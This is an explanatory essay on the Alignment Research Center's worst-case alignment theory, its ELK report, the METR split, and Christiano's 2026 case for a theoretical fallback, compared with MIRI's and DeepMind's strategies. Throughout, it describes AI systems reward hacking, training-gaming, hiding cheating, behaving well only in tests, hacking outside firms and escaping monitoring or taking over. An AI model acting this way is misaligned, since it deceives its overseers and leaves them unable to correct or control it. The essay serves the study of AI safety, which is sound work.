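# Why the Alignment Research Center kept working on worst-case alignment theory after its evaluations team left

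## What ARC was before the 2023 split and what remained afterwards

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) is a small non-profit research organisation in Berkeley, California. It works on AI alignment, the problem of building AI systems that try to do what people want them to do, and it does so mostly with mathematics. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist, founded it in 2021 after four years at OpenAI. (ARC has no connection with the ARC Prize or the ARC-AGI benchmarks, which only share its initials.)

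From 2022, ARC also housed a group that tested the newest AI models to find out whether they could do dangerous things. In December 2023 the group left to become an independent organisation called METR, and the theorists carried on at ARC. Other groups that had started from theory were turning to policy or to experiments on existing models, and people who worry about the same risks as ARC still disagree about whether it was right to keep working on theory.

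### A non-profit for theory

Christiano worked on OpenAI's safety team from January 2017 to January 2021 and started at ARC in March 2021, according to *AI alignment*, a page on his personal site. He came to theory with experience in experiments. At OpenAI he ran the language model alignment team and led the research for a well-known paper on training AI systems from human preferences, according to METR's short profile, *Paul Christiano*.

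Christiano (2021) announced ARC on 27 April 2021 in *Announcing the alignment research center*, describing it as "a new non-profit focused on intent alignment research". Intent alignment concerns what a system is trying to do, not how well it does it. A few days later, in *AMA*, an online question-and-answer session, readers asked him why he had left OpenAI. He said it was largely because he wanted to work on more conceptual and theoretical questions. He added that he had generally expected to return to such work and that OpenAI was not the best place for it.

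The Alignment Research Center (ARC) reasons that machine learning systems can behave as if they pursued goals, and that nobody has a reliable way to see or control those goals. On its home page, ARC predicts that today's techniques would produce severe misalignment if developers scaled them up far enough. Developers might adapt in time, but ARC would prefer to have methods ready beforehand that keep working as systems grow.

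That preference leads ARC to judge ideas by an unusual rule, the worst-case method. ARC rejects a proposed alignment technique as soon as its researchers can tell any plausible story of how the technique eventually fails. The story need not be likely, only consistent with what people know about the world and machine learning. Researchers can therefore discard most ideas without writing any code, and get through many quickly.

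ARC acknowledges on the same page that the method "may completely miss strategies that exploit important structure in realistic ML models". Suppose that real neural networks almost always learn to answer honestly when developers train them in a certain way, though nobody has proved why. An engineer could make good use of that fact, but ARC would reject the technique under its rule because someone can describe a network that learns to answer dishonestly under the same training.

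### The vault and the two reporters

In December 2021 ARC published its first technical report, *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021). Christiano, Cotra and Xu asked how to get an AI system to report what it knows rather than what a human observer would believe, a problem known as ELK. In the post introducing the report, *ARC's first technical report*, ARC called it the clearest way to understand both the problems it works on and its method.

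"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of a building called the SmartVault, which guards a diamond. The vault has so many sensors and moving parts that its owner cannot operate it, so an AI system does. The core of this system is a predictor, which takes the camera footage so far and a possible sequence of actions and predicts the footage that would follow. A search procedure runs many sequences of actions through the predictor, and the system carries out the one whose predicted footage looks best to people.

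People judge each plan by the camera footage it produces. A plan that stops the thief and a plan that lets the thief take the diamond while feeding the camera a false image both show a diamond on a pedestal, so the footage gives the search no basis for choosing the first. "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" supports adding more cameras, which would help for a while, but a sufficiently capable system might find a plan that falsifies the footage from all of them.

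But if the predictor correctly forecasts what a hacked camera will show, its internal calculations must reflect the hacking in some form. In this example, saying that the predictor "knows" about the hacking means only that its calculations contain this information. It doesn't imply that the system is conscious or means to lie.

Christiano and his co-authors imagine adding a second output to the predictor, called the reporter, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions like "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Developers would train the reporter on easy cases, such as when a weak AI system runs the vault and people can follow everything that happens. They would hope it keeps answering truthfully in cases that people cannot follow.

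This training could produce two quite different reporters. The direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into human terms. If the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator searches those points for the diamond and reports its location. The human simulator uses little of that internal state and answers with what a person watching the predicted footage would conclude. Their answers to the question about the pedestal compare as follows.

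| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vault stops the thief | Diamond on the pedestal | Yes | Yes |
| The thief takes the diamond in plain view | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| The thief takes the diamond and fakes the footage | Diamond on the pedestal | No | Yes |

The training data can include only events like those in the first two rows, because people can't label the others with confidence. The two reporters give the same answers on that data and earn the same score, so nobody can say in advance which one training will produce. Labeling mistakes would favor the human simulator, which would reproduce them and score higher as a result.

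### How the method works in practice

The 2021 report turns the worst-case rule into a game between a "builder" and a "breaker". The builder proposes a way to train the reporter, and the breaker describes a situation in which the proposal might fail. The builder then says which reporter ought to emerge in that situation, and the breaker describes a bad reporter that could emerge instead. The builder may object that the situation is implausible and ask for details. If the objection fails, the builder has to come up with a new proposal.

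The breaker has to meet a standard too, and must argue that the model understands the question, that its answer is plainly wrong, and that the model has the information to determine this. A case in which nobody is sure of the right answer does not meet this standard.

In one round, the builder suggests letting a person operate the vault and try to fool other people, then labelling the data with what the operator knows. Suppose the camera's software has a hundred weaknesses and the operator exploits number nine. The observers think of only a few others to check, so they miss it. A reporter that imitates the observers now loses points in training for its wrong answers, which looks like progress. But the breaker can describe a reporter that imitates an ideally careful observer, one who checks all hundred. That reporter would pass every test in training and still fail when the vault's AI exploits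 some fact about transistors that no human understands.

The builder next gives the humans AI assistants to help them learn whatever the predictor has learned. The breaker replies that ordinary training may produce some kinds of knowledge with far less computing than any process of scientific inquiry that people can follow. ARC wants a solution that needs only a little more computing than training the system without safeguards, because developers may not use one that needs much more. Within that limit, the humans could still be unable to learn some of what the predictor knows, and a reporter that imitates well-assisted humans would again look perfect in training.

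In both rounds, ARC makes the simplifying assumption that the predictor and the human each reason with a Bayes net, a diagram of variables with probabilities attached to the links between them. ARC concedes that real models will be messier, but argues that a sound technique should not fail just because a model happens to reason in this tidy way, and that messiness would probably make honesty harder to train. That seems reasonable as far as it goes, but the drawback ARC admits would also show up here, because the game cannot reveal any helpful regularity that messy real networks might have and the diagrams lack.

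Christiano and his co-authors give two reasons for accepting this drawback. They fear that a technique that works on AI systems of roughly human ability could stop working soon afterwards, perhaps without much warning and too quickly for anyone to develop another. They also have a hunch that the worst-case problem might be easier to make progress on, because a researcher can test an idea by thinking through a toy example in an afternoon instead of waiting for experiments.

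Every proposal in the report failed in the game. ARC then invited outsiders to try, offering prizes of $5,000 to $50,000 for strategies that handled every known counterexample. ARC's *Prizes for ELK proposals*, which sets out the terms, describes ELK as "currently unsolved in the worst case". ARC's *ELK prize results* includes among its honourable mentions the idea of rewarding reporters whose answers change when the world changes but the footage does not, as between the first and third rows of the table.

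In the prize announcement, ARC's researchers said they suspected that better training data would never be enough, and that a solution would have to "open up the black box" and depend on the model's structure as well as its behaviour. Much of ARC's later work follows from that suspicion, including its research on heuristic arguments, which are reasoned but unproven estimates of what a network will do.

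### The evaluations team comes and goes

The evaluations team, now METR, began inside ARC in 2022 and was then called ARC Evals. In its list of updates, METR calls 2023 its first full year of operation. Beth Barnes ran the team, with advice from Holden Karnofsky and from Christiano, who was ARC's chief executive and whose own research was still on theory. An early ARC Evals home page describes the project as "housed at" ARC and "largely siloed from ARC's other work".

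The siloing makes sense given the team's daily work. It worked with Anthropic and OpenAI to check whether their models could replicate autonomously, which meant staying running on a rented server, getting money and computing power, and using them to make more copies. A tester would connect a model to a computer, give it a task such as installing an open-source language model on a server, and watch how far it got. If the model tried to send an email, the tester intercepted it and one of the researchers wrote the reply. The best public models of the time failed at fairly basic steps, though the team warned that its tests were not yet robust.

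Evaluating models is close to the opposite of the worst-case method. Evaluators test what a particular model can do now, while ARC's theorists wanted a technique that would work for any model anyone might ever train. For that purpose, the abilities of current models hardly matter.

On 19 September 2023, ARC Evals announced that it planned to leave ARC and become a separate organisation. A week later it published a description of responsible scaling policies, in which AI companies commit to strengthening safeguards as their models become more capable. On 4 December 2023 it announced the end of its "incubation period at ARC" and renamed itself METR. Christiano was a technical adviser to METR and a member of its board, but has since given up both roles.

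In 2023, ARC's second team, which worked on evaluations under its own leader, moved out. The theorists continued the work ARC had started with, and most of them had never done evaluations. The theory team had also opened a hiring round for researchers with a theoretical background, which ARC paused in January 2024.

### Who has led ARC since

Christiano left soon after METR did, to join the U.S. government. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* names him as the institute's Head of AI Safety. *Commerce Department Announces New Leadership of US AI Safety Institute* (2024), a notice from the law firm Akin Gump, dates the appointment to 16 April 2024. On his home page, Christiano lists having been technical lead at the institute and at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as it was later renamed.

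Before Christiano's return, Jacob Hilton was ARC's executive director. Hilton has a doctorate in set theory from the University of Leeds and, like Christiano, used to work at OpenAI, where he researched reinforcement learning from human feedback, scaling laws and interpretability, according to his profile from MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers.

Christiano returned as executive director in the summer of 2026, having concluded that the field undervalued this kind of theory. He still advises the government centre. Hilton stayed on as vice-president of research. The Alignment Research Center remains tiny. Its team page, updated since Christiano's return, lists five full-time researchers (Christiano, Hilton, Victor Lecomte, Wilson Wu and Mike Winer) and one person in operations.

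### What the theorists went on doing

ARC's statements of purpose suggest that its subject did not change. An older one, Alignment Research Center's *ARC's Theoretical Alignment Research*, has the same paragraph on the worst-case method as the current home page, including the sentence about the method's drawback, and the same paragraph on future plans. In the paragraph on plans, ARC expects to stay with similar theoretical problems until it grows "more pessimistic about tractability" or becomes large enough to branch out. Over the long term, it expects to combine theory, experiments, work with AI companies, forecasting and policy. Neither version treats theory as the only thing worth doing.

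The paragraph on current work did change. In the older statement, ARC was trying to formalise explanations of how neural networks behave, so as to notice when a new input might lead to anomalous behaviour. Now it is trying to beat random sampling, which means predicting a network's average behaviour more accurately than is possible by running the network on random inputs with the same amount of computing. ARC acknowledges in its 2024 overview, *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, that it no longer pursues most of the approaches in its 2021 ELK report.

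In *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center*, a physicist who spent two weeks at ARC in late 2025 writes that he had expected something abstract. ELK had made sense to him as philosophy, but he could never turn it into experiments on existing models. Instead he found something like a university computer science group, with people arguing at a whiteboard about "astonishingly concrete" problems in combinatorics. In ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 account of the agenda, Winer also writes of a surge of technical progress, speaking for himself and not for the organisation.

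ARC's two overviews and the blog of the Alignment Research Center cover most of what it has published since the evaluations team left. The main items are these:

- 2024: *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*, on why ARC wants explanations of networks and how one might grade them.
- 2024: *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, a paper on hidden triggers in machine learning models.
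- 2024: *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks*, on the problem of very rare failures.
- 2024: *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*, on a consistency rule that good estimates might obey.
- 2024: *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, a set of experiments on small language models.
- 2024: *A bird's eye view of ARC's research*, a map of how these pieces fit together.
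- 2025: a series of essays by David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, on the agenda and the obstacles in its way.
- November 2025: a progress report by Eric Neyman on the attempt to compete with sampling.
- 2026: a method for estimating the average output of simple random networks.
- 2026: more general estimation methods, for averages of random products.
- 2026: the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge, a public contest with the company AIcrowd to improve on ARC's algorithms.
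- 2026: *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Winer's account of the agenda.

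## The case for continuing, as ARC's staff make it

In *Returning to ARC*, a public post from the summer of 2026, Christiano explains why someone would choose ambitious theory while AI safety has so much urgent work to do. He sees ARC as a fallback. Most alignment researchers are improving methods that may turn out to be good enough, and he wants another approach ready in case they aren't. The post is also a recruitment notice, which is a reason to expect some optimism, but its estimates are fairly modest.

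### Why today's methods could fail together

The argument starts from reinforcement learning, which makes up much of how developers train AI systems. A system attempts tasks, a scoring process grades the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more common. If a system learns to cheat and the developers add exercises that penalise cheating, it may stop cheating, or it may only get better at avoiding the penalty. Christiano thinks the evidence of the last few years has made the second outcome look more likely. A much more capable system of this kind might escape human control as another way of cheating. It would then have a reason to keep people from noticing, because they would try to regain control and retrain it.

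A system with a large goal of its own could be worse, and harder to spot. If it needed developers to deploy it widely, it would behave well in every test, and training would reward this behaviour without changing the goal. Both systems would be training-gaming, which means doing whatever training will reward, whether or not the developers intended it.

Christiano isn't certain that today's training leads there. He puts a 20–30% chance on existing methods of alignment and control breaking down before AI becomes "broadly superhuman", or better than people at almost everything. He explained in the comments under the post that the methods will have broken down when developers can no longer get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over.

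Christiano thinks the field's methods are less varied than they look, which would explain why that figure is high even though many people are trying many things. He sorts most current research into three kinds, by what the researchers are trying to do.

Some researchers try to shape how a model generalises to situations its training did not cover. They study how misalignment arises and adjust the training to make good behaviour more likely to carry over. This can work only if the details of training make a difference. If very capable models end up training-gaming whatever those details are, every approach of this kind fails.

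Other researchers try to prevent malicious behaviour by monitoring a model closely enough that a takeover attempt would fail, or by removing the model's incentive to make one. Both approaches require people to be able to recognise a malicious action, at least when someone points it out. Even optimists about these techniques usually expect people to lose that ability at some level of AI capability, because they will be relying on advice from AI systems they can't trust. Nobody knows where that level is. Christiano expects most of the techniques to stop working at around the same level.

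The remaining work aims to detect misalignment, through tests or through interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a network. Detection can warn people and give governments grounds to regulate, but it doesn't fix the problem. A developer who catches a misaligned model has to either go back to improving training or monitoring, both of which may already have reached their limits, or slow down.

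Christiano discussed the odds of success in a November 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026), *We could be 12 months away from AIs that can overthrow the government*. Patel's summary is that Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. This is compatible with the 20–30% chance of everything failing if shaping generalisation and preventing malicious behaviour each have about an even chance of working and fail for mostly unrelated reasons, because both would then fail about a quarter of the time. Christiano doesn't spell out this reasoning, and if the two lines of work tended to fail together, the chance of both failing could be as high as 50%.

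Plenty of people would put the figure lower. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a researcher interviewed in Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, quit his AI safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. One of his reasons is that AI improves in small steps, which lets developers fail many times and learn from their mistakes. Christiano agrees that developers can use failures to improve how they apply a method, but he doubts that this helps once no amount of extra effort makes the method work.

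### What a delay would buy

If existing methods failed, the world could slow AI development until somebody found better ones. Christiano supports preparing for such a slowdown. Christiano (2026) said in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, a set of three public lectures from November, that developers may need to slow down or stop on the current path. But in *Returning to ARC* he expects a delay to last months or years, not decades. He thinks that holding off uncontrollable AI for four years would be very hard even after dramatic evidence of danger, and that it is less likely than not to happen.

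He then pictures those months or years as a mess. The people in charge would focus mostly on immediate threats. AI systems would speed up some work, but their strategic advice and conceptual research might still be "slop", produced to look good in the short term. Even very competent AI systems would struggle to fit a long research programme into a few months. People would also need time to understand an AI system's solution in an unfamiliar field before they could trust it. Christiano doesn't think a new approach would reliably appear under those conditions, so he wants researchers to do some of the thinking now.

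Christiano points to his 2016 essay on "prosaic AI alignment", in which he guessed that a large neural network, combined with simple additions such as memory and further trained by reinforcement learning, might reach human-level ability. He considers this a good description of AI in 2026, and suspects that the remaining changes before superhuman AI will be smaller than those of the past ten years. If so, methods designed for today's networks should still apply to superhuman AI, and researchers could usefully prepare for it before it exists.

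Christiano is assessing his own predictions here, and his record is mixed. In the November interview, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (2026), he said that his most obvious mistake was about speed, since things had moved "way faster" than he anticipated. So he judged the kind of AI well but underestimated how soon it would arrive. The kind of AI matters for whether early research stays relevant, and the speed matters for whether ARC can finish in time.

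Christiano also wouldn't count on researchers finding the solution by waiting to see how current methods fail. He points to the 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing hacked into the AI company Hugging Face. He thinks a model that tried to take over the US government would be doing much the same thing with more ability, and that nothing conceptually new has to happen between the two. If he's right, researchers have already seen the failure they need to solve, and a larger version wouldn't teach them much more.

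### Why ARC should be the fallback

ARC's research is only worth having as a fallback if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the main plan. One concern is that predicting how a network will behave in new situations sounds like another attempt to understand and shape generalisation. One commenter, who found the research promising, classed it that way. Christiano accepted the label but distinguished ARC's approach from other work in that area. Most researchers there train a model on situations they can set up, then adjust the training in the hope that the model behaves well elsewhere. ARC wants to estimate from the network's internal workings how it would behave elsewhere, and to train against that estimate directly.

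Winer, in his overview for the Alignment Research Center, lays the plan out as a pipeline:

1. Monitor training, and detect structure as training adds it to the network.
2. Turn that structure into "advice", a formal description that an estimating algorithm can use.
3. Use the algorithm, along with a description of the inputs the network will meet, to estimate something that matters for safety, such as the probability of a catastrophic failure.
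4. Train the network to make that estimate lower.

ARC's methods would estimate the probability of catastrophic failure from the learned algorithm rather than from a count of observed failures, so nobody would have to wait for one to appear in testing. This is why Christiano thinks the methods would probably work even if competitive training always produced training-gaming, a case in which most other work on generalisation would fail.

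The plan will work only if the behaviour of networks has good explanations and researchers can find them with a reasonable amount of resources. Christiano thinks the explanations very likely exist, but sees a less than 50% chance of finding them within that limit. Even so, he calls ARC the most promising single backup plan. In his view, the closest alternative is the most ambitious kind of interpretability research, which aims for an understanding good enough to train against. He would judge it by the same standards as ARC's work, but thinks it significantly less likely to succeed.

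In a footnote he says that the large majority of alignment work should go into scientific understanding, and that he underrated such work in 2016. He wants only "a bit of effort" to go to fundamentally new methods. This makes his case easier to defend, because he only has to show that theory is a good use of time for the few people now at ARC, and perhaps some more like them, not that it is better than experiments in general.

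### The estimates and their arithmetic

Christiano gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' labour obsolete. To achieve them, ARC would need an automatic and efficient way to find explanations for what models trained on real-world data do. Those explanations would have to yield accurate estimates, including ones that nobody could get by running the model and counting the results.

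He thinks success would greatly reduce the risk of an AI takeover, and that doing the work now makes success significantly more likely. Including some smaller ways ARC might help, he estimates that its work over the next few years would reduce the risk by "a couple percent", for example from 20% to 19.6%.

"A couple percent" is the share of the takeover risk that ARC would remove. By his estimate, the risk would fall by 0.4 percentage points, which is 2% of the original 20%. If he is right, there is about one chance in 250 that ARC's work prevents a takeover.

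If we ignore the smaller routes and attribute the whole benefit to the 10% chance of full success, success would have to lower the risk by 4 points to give an expected reduction of 0.4 points. That would cut the risk by one fifth, from 20% to 16%.

That one fifth has to count only the risk reduction that wouldn't have happened without ARC, since other people or future AI systems might have developed the same methods in time anyway. If success halved the risk from 20% to 10%, and 40% of that reduction happened only because ARC started early, ARC would be responsible for 4 of the 10 percentage points, or one fifth of the original risk, as the estimate requires. Christiano doesn't publish a breakdown like this, but the example suggests that his figures don't require anything extraordinary once one accepts the 10%.

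The 10% chance of success is the hardest part to accept, since the required effect grows quickly as that chance shrinks. The table shows the net reduction in risk that success would need to bring, at different odds, for risk to fall by an average of 0.4 percentage points from a starting level of 20%.

| Chance that ARC succeeds | Fall in risk that success must bring | Takeover risk after success |
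|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2 points | 18% |
| 10% | 4 points | 16% |
| 5% | 8 points | 12% |
| 2% | 20 points | 0% |

If ARC has a 2% chance of achieving its ambitious goals, success would have to remove the risk entirely to reach Christiano's figure. Anyone who puts the chance lower can't reach that figure through those goals alone.

A fallback helps mainly where existing methods have broken down, and only part of the 20% comes from such cases. Christiano notes that his probability of a breakdown is close to his overall probability of a takeover, but calls this a bit of a coincidence. Developers could lose control by applying sound methods badly, and a breakdown could end well if somebody found a new method or if countries agreed not to build AI they couldn't control. Christiano doesn't say how the 20% divides. If half of it came from breakdowns, ARC's success would have to remove 4 of those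 10 points, or two fifths. A method that dealt with the cause might manage that, but it is much more than the one fifth needed if all 20 points came from breakdowns.

All of this rests on personal judgement. Christiano said in his lectures that nobody has a quantitative model or comparable past events for calculating the risk of a takeover, and the same must be true of ARC's chances. His view has been consistent, though. In October 2026, BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”* reported that he put ARC's chance of success closer to 10% than to 50%, and that he thought its research likely wouldn't fundamentally change people's ability to control AI.

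Christiano argues that ARC's theoretical work is worth doing even though it will probably fail, because the field as a whole should be making many such gambles. If every safety project with similar resources were equally promising, some would succeed and the total risk would fall substantially. As a rough example, if fifty projects each removed 2% of the remaining risk, a 20% risk would fall to about 7%. This assumes that the projects' benefits don't overlap, and Christiano himself criticizes current methods because they tend to fail together.

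### Finding out early, and growing quickly

ARC's bet would be easier to justify if a failure came to light soon, because the researchers could then move to something else. Christiano says that ARC is now pursuing a "specific and falsifiable technical bet". If the bet is going to fail, he sees a significant probability that ARC will work this out within 6–12 months, or by the summer of 2027. He doesn't say that this is more likely than not.

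The post defines success in some detail but doesn't name a result that would count as failure. Christiano comes closer in the comments, where he says ARC is prepared to give up on a method for finding explanations if it scales worse than the training process itself. He also says that ARC can't yet explain even the simplest networks to its own standard, and that explaining AlgZoo, a set of very small trained networks, would be "a huge milestone". Outsiders can check ARC's progress against these remarks. But ARC could drop one method after another without concluding that the whole programme had failed, and Christiano doesn't say how many failed methods would be enough.

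He wants ARC to grow rapidly. He advertised for a chief of staff and an automation lead, and planned to hire more researchers within a few months. The automation lead would build better tools, secure access to AI models and computing power, and make sure ARC hands over its technical work to AI as quickly as possible. ARC's researchers already rely heavily on AI.

Christiano's worry that AI systems will produce slop when people most need good research is about ambitious projects that nobody has yet systematised. It may not apply to well-defined problems. A mathematical question with a checkable answer is a much better task for an AI system, and AI has improved quickly at such questions. In the November interview that Mowshowitz quotes, Christiano names performance on computer science and mathematics research as one of two things that had recently changed his view of how fast AI might advance.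 So turning a vague hope about alignment into precise problems could be useful even if people at ARC never solve them, because AI systems might do so later.

Christiano isn't working only on theory. He said that ARC's agenda would be his main focus for six months, but he kept working one day a week at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In September he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit, with a seat on its Safety and Security Committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control to an acceptable level. He evidently doesn't regard a theoretical fallback as a substitute for oversight of the companies.

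### Whether better use of existing methods would do more

The longest dispute under the post was about the 20–30% figure. One commenter thought it made little sense to ask whether existing alignment techniques would scale, because no technique that companies had deployed looked like a candidate. The commenter wrote that most of what companies call alignment is ordinary reinforcement learning on tasks vaguely connected to good behaviour. As far as the commenter could tell, the recent cybersecurity incidents had occurred at roughly similar rates across models, even though the companies differed a good deal in their approach to alignment and their investment in it. The commenter added that companies supervised their best models so poorly that they took weeks to notice the models hacking outside firms.

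Christiano replied that existing techniques do include such humble measures, among them adjusting the reinforcement learning tasks, training a model on documents about how it should behave, and having another AI model monitor its activity. He expects these to help more than the commenter does. He also believes current systems won't take over, and that developers could use the same methods much more intensively than they do now. The commenter still found the case for scaling them up very weak, though not impossible, and neither offered measurements that could settle the disagreement.

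If the commenter is right, though, ARC's case gets stronger, because a breakdown would be much more likely than 30% and the world would need a fallback more. Christiano's own position creates a problem for ARC. If developers are nowhere near the limits of existing methods, a researcher might reduce the risk more by helping to apply them properly, which Christiano calls "one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC". He thinks it fairly likely that AI takes over even though existing methods could in principle have worked all the way to superhuman AI, because developers didn't implement them well enough. When another reader asked about this, he added that a technical person's default should be to try to reduce that danger.

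This is a large concession from someone recruiting for ARC. His defence has to be that ARC is an exception to the default, because most of the field already works on existing methods, few people work on a fallback, and the community undervalues such work. That argument is reasonable, but he estimates only what ARC would achieve. He says that very few other options compete, without estimating what the same people would achieve by, say, improving the monitoring of AI agents. So someone could agree with every figure in the post and still choose to work on monitoring.

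### How the justification has changed

ARC's staff have changed their argument since their 2021 report. They feared then that techniques would stop working soon after AI reached human level, and in 2026 they still do, but they now attach a probability to it. They also had a hunch in 2021 that the worst case might be easier to work on. They have since replaced that hunch with a particular technical goal, which ARC can measure its progress against.

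That goal took shape after Hilton wrote his overview of ARC's research in 2024. Winer explains that the overview and Matolcsi's essays omit much of what ARC's researchers now consider central, because both came out before the work on competing with sampling sped up. In his 2025 progress report, Neyman wrote that ARC was making conceptual and theoretical progress faster than he had seen at any time since he first interned there in 2022. These are insiders' impressions of their own work, but they help explain why Christiano can now talk about a falsifiable bet. In 2021 ARC usually produced a story about how a proposal might fail, but by 2026 it could compare the accuracy of two estimates of the same quantity.

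Christiano's estimate of the time available has changed even more. When Patel first interviewed him, in *Preventing an AI takeover* (2023), ARC still had its evaluations team, and Christiano put the chance of powerful AI at 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040. A theorist with those expectations could plan for a decade or more of research. In the November 2026 interview, Christiano told Patel there was maybe a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development did not slow. The figures may not refer to exactly the same level of ability, but no plausible difference in definition explains a shift that large.

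Shorter timelines pose a problem for the case for ARC. Its 10% chance is of succeeding before superhuman AI arrives, and its best hope of recognising a failure is within 6–12 months. If superintelligence came within the year, ARC might not learn whether its approach works until it was too late to use it. AI could also speed up the research, so the net effect on ARC's odds is hard to judge. According to Patel's summary, Christiano expects that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few generations of models, after which the hope is that AI systems will work out the rest themselves.

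## The case for moving to evaluations, policy or nearer-term research

A shortage of time is also one of the main reasons other people who share ARC's fears work on other things. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) was one of the first organisations to work on alignment, but it now prioritises policy and public communication because it lost hope in technical work, both theoretical and experimental. The interpretability team at Google DeepMind, by contrast, gave up trying to understand neural networks completely because its members had come to think that technical methods that take less effort would do more good.

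METR, the former evaluations team, fits neither description, because it had no theoretical programme to give up. Redwood Research, another safety non-profit, also moved towards more practical work over these years.

### Too little time

Eliezer Yudkowsky founded MIRI in 2000 with Brian and Sabine Atkins, at first to bring about smarter-than-human AI as quickly as possible. He had assumed that a more intelligent system would also be more moral, but decided he was wrong and turned MIRI towards alignment around 2003. In an appeal to donors, MIRI (2025) said technical research was its main focus until about 2022.

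In early 2024 Malo Bourgon, chief executive of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), set out a new strategy with three objectives. The first was policy, particularly an international agreement to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI. The second was public communication, which he saw as support for the policy work. The third was research, which he expected to have a lower priority than the other two. He wrote that MIRI had become more pessimistic about technical work succeeding unless policy gave researchers more time.

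MIRI worried more about how much work alignment would take than about how soon superhuman AI would arrive. When it polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median forecast was that artificial general intelligence was nine years away. The mean was 14.6 years, partly because one person answered 52. Bourgon thought that people understood far less about aligning superhuman AI than they would probably need to, and that the field, including MIRI, had made little progress. Some of his colleagues had also been impressed enough by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to think that dangerous AI might need few further advances in algorithms.

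Bourgon noted that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, now MIRI's president, went further and thought people shouldn't attempt technical alignment at all with their present mental abilities. They wanted humanity to enhance its intelligence first, perhaps by copying minds into computers, and leave alignment to the smarter people who resulted.

The argument about time applies fully to ARC, since MIRI was judging the whole field. It may even be stronger now. MIRI lost hope in technical research with a median of nine years to go, while Patel reports that Christiano sees a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a single year if nobody slows down. Christiano replies that a fallback with a 10% chance of success is still worth a few people's time. Someone who shares MIRI's view of the difficulty would reject the 10% estimate, and little beyond personal judgement can settle who is right.

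But MIRI's pessimism applied only if policy failed to gain more time. In its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024), MIRI hoped for agreements that would hold back frontier AI "for a very long time". Such agreements would greatly weaken its main objection to technical research. They would also give ARC less reason to hurry, because with decades available other people could develop the same methods later. ARC's early start is most valuable if the world gains a few years, which might be enough to finish an existing research programme but not to complete a new one. Christiano expects a delay of roughly that length at best, while MIRI is working for a much longer one.

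Some readers thought MIRI had given up too soon. One commenter under the strategy update believed researchers might solve technical alignment, or at least become much less confused about it, within ten years. The commenter estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach, and that many of them shared the same background assumptions. Physicists spent decades looking for the ether because they took absolute rest for granted, until Einstein dropped the assumption. If alignment is similar, we can infer little about the next decade from slow progress in the last one.

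That is a reason to keep several small theory groups going, including ARC, but it's hard to know how much weight to give it, because people remember the problems that were solved by a sudden insight better than the ones that weren't.

### Few usable techniques

In December 2020 Soares wrote that the research push MIRI began in 2017 had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main work. MIRI now says on its website that its efforts failed to prevent the current emergency. The Brazilian magazine Exame reports in *'Se eu estiver certo, não haverá sobreviventes'* (2026) that Soares spent about a decade on the technical problem, and presents his 2025 book with Yudkowsky, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as the point at which he gave up that work.

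MIRI's history is weaker evidence against theory than it first appears. Bourgon describes the 2017 programme as heavy on engineering, so its failure isn't evidence against theory alone. The team for MIRI's more theoretical programme, agent foundations, stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, though MIRI made no effort to expand it. Bourgon's complaint was about the field as a whole, where he thought most researchers were working on topics unrelated to the core difficulties, or in ways that assumed those difficulties away.

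ARC has a good answer to the second half of that complaint, because its worst-case method is meant to stop researchers from assuming away the hard part. Its record is harder to defend, since none of its 2021 proposals for ELK survived, and five years after its founding it is still working towards a method that a developer could use.

Ambitious interpretability also has a discouraging record, and many more people have tried it. The field grew from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years, according to Robert Wiblin's introduction to an interview with Neel Nanda, who leads the Google DeepMind team. Nanda helped found the field, but he now thinks its most ambitious version is "probably dead". In a passage a reader posted under the heading *Interview Neel Nanda on the race to read AI minds*, he says models have turned out to be complicated and messy, and he doesn't expect people to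 understand them well enough to give the robust guarantees some had wanted.

This counts only partly against ARC, because ARC needs an explanation that an algorithm can use, whereas interpretability researchers have usually wanted one that a person can follow. In the comments on *Returning to ARC*, a reader asked what it would mean to explain a chess-playing AI. Christiano replied that the explanation should make it possible to predict how often the AI wins from a given position with less computation than playing the games takes, but that it wouldn't let anyone teach a person the rules of chess. A network could therefore have an explanation of this kind even if it were too messy for any person to understand.

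ARC has also made its task harder by aiming to capture all the structure a network has learned, without leaving out awkward details as models get larger. Christiano called both his own agenda and traditional ambitious interpretability "extremely hard", and said he understood why people were trying something more pragmatic.

### Better evidence from existing models

Nanda's team at Google DeepMind set out its new approach in late 2025 in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. The team had stopped trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. It now chose problems that suited its particular skills and that it considered directly relevant to making advanced AI go well, and it measured its progress on proxy tasks. A proxy task stands in for a later goal and can be scored today. For example, researchers could train a model to hide a fact and then compare how often different methods uncover it.

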